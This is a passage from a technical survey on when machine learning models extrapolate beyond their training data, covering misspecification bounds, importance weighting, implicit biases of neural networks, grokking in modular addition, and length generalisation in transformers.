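The training error does not show that the frequency is 10% too low. It averaged 0.004 with that frequency and 0.008 with the correct one, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the frequency is 10% too high, the training error rises to 0.07. The network's output then repeats every 5.71 units, which is less than the width of the window, so the network has to give the same prediction at pairs of inputs near opposite ends of the window, where the true values differ.

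### The right features for only some inputs

Another experiment used four inputs and gave the network the correct sines and cosines for only some of them, leaving the others raw.

| Inputs with correct features | Error on the training window | Error one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.353 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.013 | 0.599 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.019 | 0.535 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

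Partly correct features did worse than none, and both did worse than always predicting the average, which gives 0.246. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product of all four sines in the true function, since a network that gets one factor wrong gets the whole product wrong. This can only partly explain the result, because the product accounts for about 13% of the true function's variance. The rest comes from a plain sum, in which correct features for one input should help regardless of how the network handles the other inputs. But the network does not have to keep these contributions separate, and nothing constrains its response to raw inputs outside their training range. The results are averages over three runs with one true function and one kind of network, but they show that making a class partly right does not always improve its extrapolation.

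### When the class is nearly right

Exact realisability is a strict requirement, so it is useful to know what happens when the class comes close to the true function everywhere. Suppose some function g in the class is never more than ε away from f. Write ‖r‖_P and ‖r‖_Q for the root-mean-square size of a function r under the training and test distributions. The error of the fitted function f̂ then satisfies

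‖f̂ − f‖_Q ≤ ‖f̂ − g‖_Q + ‖g − f‖_Q

≤ √Γ · ‖f̂ − g‖_P + ε

≤ √Γ · (‖f̂ − f‖_P + ε) + ε

The first line is the triangle inequality. The second uses Γ, which applies to f̂ − g because f̂ and g are both in the class, and a class of weighted sums of features also contains their difference. The third applies the triangle inequality again on the training region. The test error is therefore at most √Γ(training error + ε) + ε. With unlimited data, the errors of the least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every function in such a class, and the bound improves to (√Γ + 1)ε.

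For lines trained on [0, 1] and tested on [2, 3], Γ is 50. The line with the smallest maximum error against x² over all of [0, 3] is 3x − 9/8, which is off by at most 1.125. The bound with unlimited data is 8.07 × 1.125, or about 9.1, and the actual test error is 4.2. Ignoring ε and multiplying the training error of 0.075 by √50 would give an incorrect bound of 0.53, about an eighth of the actual test error.

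How much a small ε matters depends on Γ. For waves of known frequency, fitted on one full period and tested on another, Γ is 1. If the truth is such a wave plus a disturbance of at most 0.01, the error in the limit is at most 0.02, however far away the test period is. For degree-five polynomials fitted on [0, 1] and tested on [2, 3], √Γ is about 37,000, and the same disturbance allows an error of up to 370.

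A frequency that is 10% off is not nearly right in this sense. Over a long enough range, every wave of frequency 0.9 differs from sin x by at least 1 at some point, so ε is as large as the amplitude of sin x.

The large error that the factor √Γ allows can actually occur. Let the true function be 0.001 times the Chebyshev polynomial T₉ on [−1, 1], and zero everywhere else. The zero polynomial is then within 0.001 of the truth at every input. But on noiseless data from [−1, 1], least squares over polynomials of degree nine returns 0.001 · T₉, which fits the data exactly. At x = 2 this polynomial predicts about 70, while the true value is 0.

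Wei and colleagues use a bound without ε, although their polynomial class contains the true function in only one of the five physical systems they study. For the other four, they argue that the measured quantity is smooth enough for a low-degree polynomial to approximate it closely. Their bound held in all five systems at every training-set size they tried. The inequality above helps explain why, since ε makes little difference when it is small compared with the training error. But the bound cannot hold for every smooth function, because it fails for the parabola x², which is infinitely differentiable.

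### Weighting the data towards the test region

*Importance weighting*, which Shimodaira analysed in 2000, aims the fit at the test distribution instead of the training distribution. If p and q are the densities of the training and test inputs, each reading gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the method minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Importance weighting multiplies the error on each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. An input that is twice as common in testing therefore counts twice. The expected value of the average weighted error is the error under the test distribution, so with unlimited data the fitted function converges to the function in the class that best approximates the truth on the test inputs.

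Suppose we fit a line to x² with inputs from [0, 1], but will use it only on [1/2, 1]. The weights are 2 on [1/2, 1] and 0 on the rest of [0, 1]. Weighting changes the limit of the fitted line from x − 1/6 to 1.5x − 0.54, and reduces the mean squared error on [1/2, 1] from 0.0056 to 0.00035.

If the true function had been a line, weighting would have doubled the expected squared error on [1/2, 1], from 2σ²/n to 4σ²/n for large n. The unweighted fit would already converge to the true line, and weighting discards half the readings.

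Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters. Shimodaira had shown that, for large samples, unweighted maximum likelihood is the most accurate of the weighted versions when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions and with enough data, no method of any kind can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The error is proportional to

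Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices, which measure how much a reading from the training or test distribution reveals about the parameters. The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. For least squares, I_S and I_T are the feature covariances B and A from the previous section divided by σ², so Γ is the largest of these eigenvalues. For lines trained on [0, 1] and tested on [2, 3], the trace is 50, and the expected squared error is about 50σ²/n.

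This result does not require q(x)/p(x) to be bounded. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are d independent normal variables with variance 1, and the test distribution differs only in its mean. The ratio of the densities grows without limit in the direction of the shift, but if the mean moves by a distance s, the trace is only s² + d. With 100 inputs, moving the mean by 10 units doubles the error.

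The result for unweighted maximum likelihood requires the model to be correct. Ge and colleagues also prove that, for some misspecified models, the unweighted estimate converges to the wrong limit, while the weighted estimate converges to the best fit for the test distribution. Their guarantee for the weighted estimate requires the ratio of test to training density, q(x)/p(x), to be bounded, so the training data must cover the test region.

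### One fit for many test distributions

Weighting also requires us to know the test distribution in advance. Amortila and colleagues study the case where we know only that the test density is at most κ times the training density everywhere. They assume that some function g in the class is within ε of the truth at every input, so g has a mean squared error of at most ε² under any test distribution. They prove that ERM's mean squared error on the test distribution can be as large as κε², even with unlimited data, and they call this *misspecification amplification*.

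Their construction uses a class of two functions. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 25, one function, g, is off by 0.1 at every input, so its mean squared error in training is 0.01. The other is exactly right on 96% of the training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Its mean squared error is slightly less than 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so ERM selects it. If all the test inputs fall in that 4%, which κ = 25 allows, its mean squared error is almost 0.25, compared with 0.01 for g.

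ERM makes the wrong choice because small gains on 96% of the inputs outweigh a large loss on the rest. The remedy that Amortila and colleagues propose, *disagreement-based regression*, ignores the small gains. For each pair of functions f and g in the class, it compares their squared errors only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It then chooses the f that does best in its least favourable comparison:

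minimise over f the maximum over g of (1/n) Σᵢ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, suppose both functions predict too high and τ = 0.3. Their predictions differ by about 0.1 on the 96% and by about 0.4 on the 4%, so only the 4% counts. The function g has a much smaller error there, so the method chooses it.

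With unlimited data, the method's test error is at most a constant times ε², whatever the value of κ. With limited data, noise adds a further error that still grows with κ, as it does for ERM. The main theorem requires τ to be at least 3ε, so users need some idea of how wrong their class is. However, Amortila and colleagues also give a version that adapts to an unknown ε.

The assumption that g is close to the truth *everywhere* is essential. If we know only that some function in the class has a small average error in training, its errors may be concentrated in the bad 4%. If the class contains no other function, any method that chooses from the class must return this one.

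### Test inputs outside the support

Importance weighting and disagreement-based regression both need the test inputs to lie inside the training support. Outside it, the training density p(x) is zero, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is infinite and there are no readings to apply it to. Choosing other weights for the readings we have may not help much. However we weight readings of x² from [0, 1], the best line crosses the parabola at two points a and b between 0 and 1. Its error at x = 3 is (3 − a)(3 − b), which is at least 4, so the line predicts at most 5 there, while the true value is 9.

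A finite Γ cannot replace a bounded density ratio. Amortila and colleagues discuss this distinction in reinforcement learning, where they use their method to fit value functions. The method avoids amplification when the density ratio is bounded. Earlier lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable in the worst case if we know only that the errors of functions in the class cannot grow too much between the two distributions, a condition similar to a finite Γ.

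The Chebyshev example shows why. The polynomials 0 and 0.001 · T₉ differ by at most 0.001 on [−1, 1], but at x = 2 they predict 0 and about 70. If we know only that the class is within 0.001 of the truth everywhere, we cannot tell from the data which polynomial is better outside the window.

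## What do neural networks do, given that they can represent almost anything?

A large neural network can closely approximate the true function on any bounded region, so its class is nearly realisable there. But adding one ReLU unit can change the function beyond the training window without changing the training error. Γ is therefore infinite, and the bound for nearly correct classes gives no guarantee.

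The network's predictions outside the window therefore depend on which of the many well-fitting functions the training procedure returns. For the bent sines, sin x + c · max(0, x − π), gradient descent starts from some value of c and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the training error. That error does not depend on c when the training inputs are below π, so c keeps its starting value, and the prediction at 7.85 depends on that value. Researchers call a preference among well-fitting functions an *implicit bias* when it comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and they have worked out what it is for a few kinds of network.

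### Straight lines away from the data

Experiments in 1992 showed that ordinary networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explained much of this for ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). They proved that the network's output approaches a straight line as we move away from the origin in any fixed direction. The gap between the output's slope and its final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance travelled. (This is a different team from the Xu, Bastani and Bastani of the quadratic networks.)

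The proof covers two-layer networks in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights and trains in infinitesimally small steps. Its weights then barely move, so training amounts to regression with a fixed set of features. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to deeper networks.

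Any ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear as inputs move away from the training data in any direction. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary, finite networks are already close to linear just outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to their predictions always explained more than 99% of the variance. This held for different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

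A ReLU network's slope can differ from one direction to another, so the network can extrapolate |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin. In the experiments, it did so with suitable training settings, but it failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots.

Linear targets worked with a wide range of settings, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Consider a network with one input and no constant terms. It can compute only functions of the form

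A · max(0, x) + B · max(0, −x)

and the target 3x corresponds to A = 3 and B = −3. Training examples at positive x determine A. They say nothing about B, because the units that respond to negative inputs output zero on all of them, so gradient descent leaves those units at their random starting weights. For the class of straight lines through the origin, a single example at x = 1 would have been enough.

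Xu and colleagues prove a general version for d inputs, again in the neural tangent kernel regime. A two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear target exactly from 2d examples if the examples are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. With randomly drawn data, the network converges to the target if the support of the distribution contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign. They describe their condition as similar to identifiability for linear models, but stricter. A network can represent more functions than a linear model, so it needs more data to rule out the wrong ones, even when the target is linear.

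### Changing the activation function

ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines because of the ReLU itself, and networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target. Networks with tanh units, whose output levels off on both sides, extrapolated the tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic targets with two layers but not with four, because each added layer raises the degree of the polynomial.

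Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together. They proved that a degree-N network of this kind continues along each direction as a polynomial of degree at most N. They also state that the degree-two version recovers every quadratic target exactly from the unit vectors and their negatives. Those examples cannot be enough if the target contains a product such as x₁x₂, because the product is zero at all of them. Experiments that vary one factor at a time miss interactions between factors for the same reason.

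Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, far enough from the origin, every ReLU network of fixed size approaches a linear function and every tanh network approaches a constant. Neither can therefore follow a periodic target indefinitely, however it is trained. On a bounded region, some network does match the sine closely, and the failure there is that training selects a different one. In the sine experiment of Aguilar and colleagues, the raw-input network, which had an error of 155.9%, used tanh units, and its output beyond the window was a smooth curve that gradually levelled off.

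The obvious repair is to use the sine itself as the activation, but such networks are hard to train because the error has a great many local minima. Ziyin and colleagues proposed a compromise that they call Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a

Its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative, so it rises steadily like an ordinary activation while also containing a wave. Two units are enough to build a sine. Take a = 1 and u = x/2 − π/4. The straight parts of Snake(u) and Snake(−u) cancel when we add them, which leaves 2 sin²u, and so

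1 − Snake(u) − Snake(−u) = cos 2u = sin x

for every x. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any continuous periodic function on the entire line. When they fitted sin x, ReLU and tanh networks missed the periodic pattern outside the data, while a Snake network continued the wave at the right frequency with a slightly wrong height.

The theorem concerns which functions the weights can express. Snake puts the sine in the model class, but training may not find the weights that produce it. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the original training set-up and found that training often pushed the frequencies in Snake networks as high as possible and missed the correct solution. When the parameter a was also trainable, the networks failed even to learn the Snake function. A wave of very high frequency can pass close to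 any finite set of readings, so the training data do little to rule out such frequencies.

### The lowest-degree rule

When the inputs are strings of bits, theorists can describe more precisely which function training selects. If we write each bit x as +1 or −1, then x² = 1, so every function of the bits is a polynomial in which no variable appears twice in a term. The polynomial's degree is the number of variables in its longest term.

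Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, train a model on every input outside an excluded region, then examine its predictions inside that region. This removes sampling error, so any mistake comes from which function training selects among those that fit the data perfectly.

Suppose the true function is x₀x₁, and the pair (−1, −1) never occurs in training. The data then give three facts:

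| x₀ | x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |

The product (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is zero in all three rows, so for every c the function

x₀x₁ + c(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = c − cx₀ − cx₁ + (1 + c)x₀x₁

fits perfectly. At the missing input it equals 1 + 4c. The true function has c = 0 and gives 1. The only choice that removes the degree-two term is c = −1, which leaves x₀ + x₁ − 1 and gives −3.

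Abbe and colleagues prove that a *random features model* learns the second function. This model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. With enough units it can represent x₀x₁ exactly, so the class contains the true function. The model still predicts −3 at the missing input, even though the data have no noise.

This happens because high-degree terms are weak in the random units. With d input bits, the squared strength of a degree-k term in a typical unit is of order 1/dᵏ, so the squares of the output weights must sum to order dᵏ to give that term a coefficient of 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest output weights, so it uses a lower-degree substitute for a high-degree term wherever one fits the data.

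A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. If a coefficient on a degree-k term costs exactly dᵏ times its square, the functions above have a total cost of

c² + 2dc² + d²(1 + c)²

which is smallest at c = −d²/(1 + d)². For 15 bits this is −0.88, and the prediction at the missing input is −2.5. As d grows, c approaches −1 and the prediction approaches −3.

The theorem assumes that the true function depends on a fixed number of bits while d and the number of units grow without limit. It also assumes that the activation function can express every degree up to that fixed number. ReLU satisfies this only partly, so the bias is weaker with ReLU. If several functions have the same highest degree, the rule selects the one with the least weight on its terms of that degree, breaking ties by the weight on the next degree down, and so on until only one function is left.

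In experiments with 15 bits, Abbe and colleagues found that small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, followed nearly the same pattern. One target was unchanged by cyclic shifts of the bits, but the Transformer still learned the lowest-degree function that fit the training data, which lacked this symmetry. Ordinary multi-layer networks followed the lowest-degree rule less closely, as did networks trained with very large learning rates.

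The rule can produce the right answer. If a bit equals 1 throughout training and the true output does not depend on it, the lowest-degree function ignores that bit too. But for the majority vote of three people, with the first two never both voting −1 in training, the rule gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

When the first two vote −1 and the third votes +1, this function returns +1, but the majority is −1. For a model with this bias to extrapolate correctly, its class must contain the true function, and that function must also be the lowest-degree fit to the training data.

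### Inputs with more than two values

The rule depends on the way the inputs are coded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give a case in which a random features model breaks it. The true function is the constant 1, and x₁ equals 1 in all the training data, while the other inputs take at least three values each. With the activation (1 + x)², the model converges to

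(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

This function equals 1 on the training data, but it has degree one, even though a constant fits equally well. It predicts 0.2 at x₁ = −1 and 5 at x₁ = 11.

With ±1 inputs, the strengths of different terms in the random units are uncorrelated, so each term adds its own penalty. With other inputs the strengths are correlated, and a mixture of terms can have a smaller penalty than a single term. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the lowest-degree rule holds again if the first layer's random weights are very small and the activation is a polynomial with no missing powers.

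It also returns if each input is one of the nth *roots of unity*, which are n points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane. For n = 2 these points are +1 and −1, so this extends the Boolean result.

Transformers did not follow the rule consistently. Pushkin and colleagues trained one on the product x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 and 1, where at least one of the two factors always equalled 1. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. Instead, the Transformer's coefficients settled close to those of a degree-four polynomial:

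½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

On all nine input pairs, this polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This simple rule fits the training data because, when no value exceeds 1, multiplying a value by 1 gives the same result as taking the smaller of that value and 1. When both inputs are −1, however, the product is 1 and the smaller value is −1. Polynomial degree is therefore not always a good measure of what a Transformer treats as simple.

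### Modular addition

Training can also find the right form without anyone supplying it. The best-studied case is addition modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Networks trained on this task often fit the training examples perfectly but do badly on the others for a long time, then suddenly improve on them. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, called *grokking*, in 2022.

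Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes next to 6. It soon got all the training pairs right, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the held-out pairs right.

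They then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It uses a few frequencies of the form w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and proceeds as follows:

1. It converts the two numbers a and b to cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. It combines these into cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), using the standard identities for the sum of two angles.
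3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos w(a + b − c) and adds the results over the frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

The network needs no separate step for the wrap-around, because 150 and 37 are at the same point on each circle. For the correct c, every cosine equals 1. A wrong candidate can score almost as high at a single frequency. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14. But this network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and with equal weights the same wrong answer totals only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

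Removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced its error measure by 70%, so they had only added noise.

The training data did not determine this solution. A lookup table that stores the training pairs and gives arbitrary answers for the remaining 8,900 or so fits the data equally well, and the network first learned something similar. Nanda and colleagues found that it never reached the general solution without *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, or some other form of regularisation. The trigonometric method fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* also concludes that some property of the learning process favoured the general method, since both methods fit the training data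 equally well.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account for two-layer networks. Each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the two layers grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit, so the frequency each unit learns depends on its random starting weights.

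In their grokking experiment, the network was trained on addition modulo 23 with 75% of the pairs. At the end of the memorising stage, it was right only on the training pairs and the same pairs in reverse order. It gave the right answer for 5 + 9 if it had seen 9 + 5, because its architecture treats the two inputs alike. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit, and the error on the other pairs fell.

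Networks can generalise without the long delay. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that a network that generalised late and one that improved steadily both ended with Fourier features. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test error disappears.

These results concern an easier problem than predicting a sine beyond its window. The training pairs are a random sample of all pairs, so the held-out pairs lie inside the training support, and each number appears in many training pairs. The held-out pairs are still hard to predict because no pair has neighbours from which to interpolate.

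### Pretrained models

Each network so far learned a single task from scratch. More recently, people often take a large model already trained on many data sets and give it their own data as part of the input. Aguilar and colleagues tested two such models: TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. They kept both models' weights fixed and changed only the form of the input.

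| Model | Sine, raw x | Sine, Fourier features | x², logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% | 85.4% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% | 28.3% |

The figures are errors outside the training window, relative to the average size of the true function. TabPFN did worse than the small network when given only x, but its predictions were almost exact when it was given sin x and cos x, which map the test region back onto the training data.

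TimesFM did much better than the others on raw data, which suggests that its pretraining favours periodic continuations. Another run supports this: when Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the sine's degree-nine Taylor polynomial, TimesFM still continued the data as a wave. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had generated the data. Pretraining can thus supply a rule for continuing the data, and the forecast is good when the true function follows that rule.

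Taking logarithms of both input and output did not help TabPFN, whose error on the power law was 85.4% with them and 80.3% without them. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to its predictions staying near the range of outputs in the training data. Always predicting 4, the largest value of x² in the training window, would give an error of about 90%. Even with logarithms, a model has to extend a straight line beyond the data, which TimesFM did only partly.

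## When do sequence models trained on short inputs work on longer ones?

In many tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance, adding two long numbers or predicting the next word, the input is a string of symbols. The string can have any length, but training can cover only strings up to some length N. Researchers call success on longer strings *length generalisation*. It is a discrete form of extrapolation in which the training support is the set of all strings of up to N symbols.

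There are finitely many strings up to length N, so in principle we can have the correct answer for each, without noise. The remaining requirement is unique continuation, which means that any two functions in the class that agree on all these strings agree on every string. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, call the smallest N for which this holds the *length complexity* of the class.

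### Automata with few states

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a table gives its next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Each state is labelled "yes" or "no", and the automaton's answer for a string is the label of the state it ends in. Chen and colleagues show that if the true function is an automaton with n states, its answers for all strings up to length 2n − 2 are enough to identify it.

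For n = 2 the bound is 2. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the answers are "no" for the empty string, "no" for 0 and "yes" for 1. The start state must then have the label "no", and a 1 moves the machine to the other state, which has the label "yes". We do not yet know where the machine goes from there. Four rules remain, and the strings 10 and 11 separate them:

| Rule for answering "yes" | Answer for 10 | Answer for 11 |
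|---|---|---|
| The number of 1s is odd | yes | no |
| There is at least one 1 | yes | yes |
| The last symbol is 1 | no | yes |
| The string ends in an odd number of 1s | no | no |

If neither single symbol had changed the answer, the function would have been constant. So the answers for the seven strings of up to two symbols always determine a two-state automaton's answer for every string, however long.

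For larger n, we can pool the 2n states of the two automata and group together those that give the same answers for every continuation of up to k symbols. For k = 0 there are at most two groups, "yes" and "no". Each time k increases by one, either some group splits or no group will ever split again. There can be at most 2n groups, so splitting ends by k = 2n − 2. If the two start states still share a group at that point, the automata agree on every string. For ten-state automata, this means checking strings of up to 18 symbols, of which there are 524,287.

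The limit on the number of states is necessary. The rules "always answer no" and "answer yes if the string has more than N symbols" agree on all strings up to length N. The second rule needs N + 2 states, so the limit excludes it when N is large enough. The class of all finite automata contains such a pair for every N, so it does not have unique continuation from strings up to any fixed length.

A learner does not need to be given n if it always picks the smallest automaton that fits the data, because once the data include all strings up to length 2n − 2, no wrong automaton with n or fewer states fits them. Chen and colleagues prove that picking the simplest function that fits is the best strategy for any class and any measure of complexity, in the sense that no other method can guarantee success from shorter strings. But without n, there is no way to tell when the strings are long enough.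 Finding the smallest automaton is also computationally hard.

### When nobody can calculate how long is enough

*Context-free grammars* can describe structures nested to any depth, such as brackets inside brackets, which finite automata cannot. Only finitely many grammars have a given size, so inputs up to some finite length N are enough to tell apart all those that describe different languages. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate such an N from the size.

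If an algorithm could calculate the required length N, we could use it to decide whether two grammars describe the same set of strings, by comparing them on every string up to that length. No algorithm can decide this question in general, so no algorithm can calculate N. The required length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of the grammar's size.

If the model class contains the true grammar, a learner that picks the simplest grammar consistent with all strings up to length N will still be right once N is large enough. Chen and colleagues adapt this result from Gold's 1967 work. We can't work out in advance how large N must be.

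### What one transformer can do at every length

Transformers trained on short strings handle longer ones well on some tasks and badly on others. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers succeed on tasks that can be solved by a short program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. The conjecture fitted the experiments, but nobody had fully defined the language, so it was hard to prove that a task lay outside it. Huang, Yang and colleagues made the conjecture precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024).

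Realisability on the whole input space requires a single method that works at every length, which is a stronger condition than being able to solve the task at each length. For example, one transformer can compute whether the number of 1s is odd for strings of up to 50 symbols, and another can do it for strings of up to 100, but the two may use entirely different methods.

Huang and colleagues represent a single method by a *limit transformer*, which accepts strings of any length and stores its parameters with a fixed number of bits. For their main theorem, they allow it to use a symbol's position in only two ways. The vectors that mark positions must repeat with a fixed period, and any other effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between two symbols and vanish beyond some fixed distance. (*Attention* is the operation by which a transformer combines information from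 earlier symbols.)

The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner picks from the transformers that accept up to n symbols and match the true function on every string of up to n/2 symbols, choosing one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up several quantities, including the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention that depends on position alone.

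If a limit transformer of the permitted kind can express the true function, the scores stay bounded as n grows, and from some n onwards the learner's choice is correct on all strings of up to n symbols. The converse also holds. The proof resembles the argument for grammars, in that a bounded score leaves only finitely many underlying methods, and each wrong one eventually fails on a string short enough to be in the training data.

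To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts. Such a program can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, or whether brackets of one type balance. Every C-RASP program that obeys the same restrictions on position corresponds to a permitted limit transformer. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has since become the standard way to study such guarantees. An extension called C*-RASP also covers vocabularies that grow.

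A permitted limit transformer cannot copy arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove that everything it uses from the first N symbols of a string fits into a number of bits proportional to log N, whereas copying N arbitrary symbols requires a number of bits proportional to N. The model can copy a string in which no symbol repeats, because it can find the current symbol's earlier occurrence and output the symbol that followed it.

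Some much simpler tasks also lie outside C-RASP. One is parity, which means deciding whether a count is odd or even. Another is deciding whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a, b and e was a b. A two-state automaton can do either task, so a learner that considers only two-state automata could identify the right one from strings of length two. Both tasks are hard for a transformer at any training length, so the model class matters a great deal even when the true function is very simple.

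Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. They found suitable C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings for the 13 sets with programs but not for the four without. The existence of a program also predicted whether the transformers generalised on the algorithmic tasks.

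This is good evidence that the theory is a useful guide to which tasks models can generalise on, although the tests went only to three times the training length. The experimenters also searched for training settings that worked on lengths up to 100, so the models had some indirect help from strings longer than those they trained on. The theorem gives no estimate of the length at which generalisation begins.

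### How long the training strings must be

Several teams have since tried to calculate that length. Chen and colleagues begin with one-layer C-RASP programs of the form

answer "yes" if a · (number of 1s) − b · (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. The majority rule is the case a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. They prove that strings of length proportional to T² are enough to identify the program.

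The square comes from how close two programs' thresholds can be. For long strings, each program's threshold for the fraction of 1s is b/a, and two different fractions with denominators up to T can differ by as little as about 1/T². For T = 10, for example, 8/9 and 9/10 differ by 1/90. A string may need a few times T² symbols before the two thresholds are certain to be at least one symbol apart, so that the programs give different answers on some string of that length. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with K first-layer units, the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

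Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work with limit transformers directly. If two one-layer models differ by at most ε on all strings up to a certain length, they differ by at most a constant times ε on every string. That length is at most proportional to the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²

p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. Δ is the period of the position vectors, τ is how far other position effects reach, and |Σ| is the number of different symbols. In the second expression, doubling the period multiplies the length by 128, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

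The proof replaces each long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both models. If a model depends only on the proportions of a and b, then a string with 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's has the same effect as one with six a's and four b's. The models agree on the short string, so they must nearly agree on the long one. The paper also proves a bound for two-layer models.

A larger formula would not extend these results to every transformer. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP with two or more layers, or for transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention.

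The proof turns equations into strings. For example, a string can represent 2 × 3 = 6 with two x's followed by three blocks, each containing two z's and one y. A C-RASP program can compare counts to check that every block has as many z's as there are x's, which makes the total number of z's equal to the product. Yang and colleagues combine such checks to build a program for any polynomial equation. The program accepts a string only if it represents a whole-number solution, so it rejects every string if the equation has no such solution.

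Telling this program apart from "always answer no" therefore requires finding out whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that for all equations. The earlier bounds still hold because they apply to narrower classes. The two-layer programs that Chen and colleagues study cannot include constants such as the 4 in "the a's outnumber the b's by at most 4". Izzo and colleagues limit how abruptly the model's output can change.

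Rounding inside attention as well makes it possible to bound the length of training strings needed, but the bound is exponential in the size of the model. Yang and colleagues show that exponential length is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can be built to answer "yes" only when a string contains at least 2^p a's. For p = 16, that is 65,536, and on every shorter string the model gives the same output as one that always answers "no". Much shorter training strings are enough for many useful functions, but a guarantee for the whole class has to cover this one too.

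### A few long strings or many short ones

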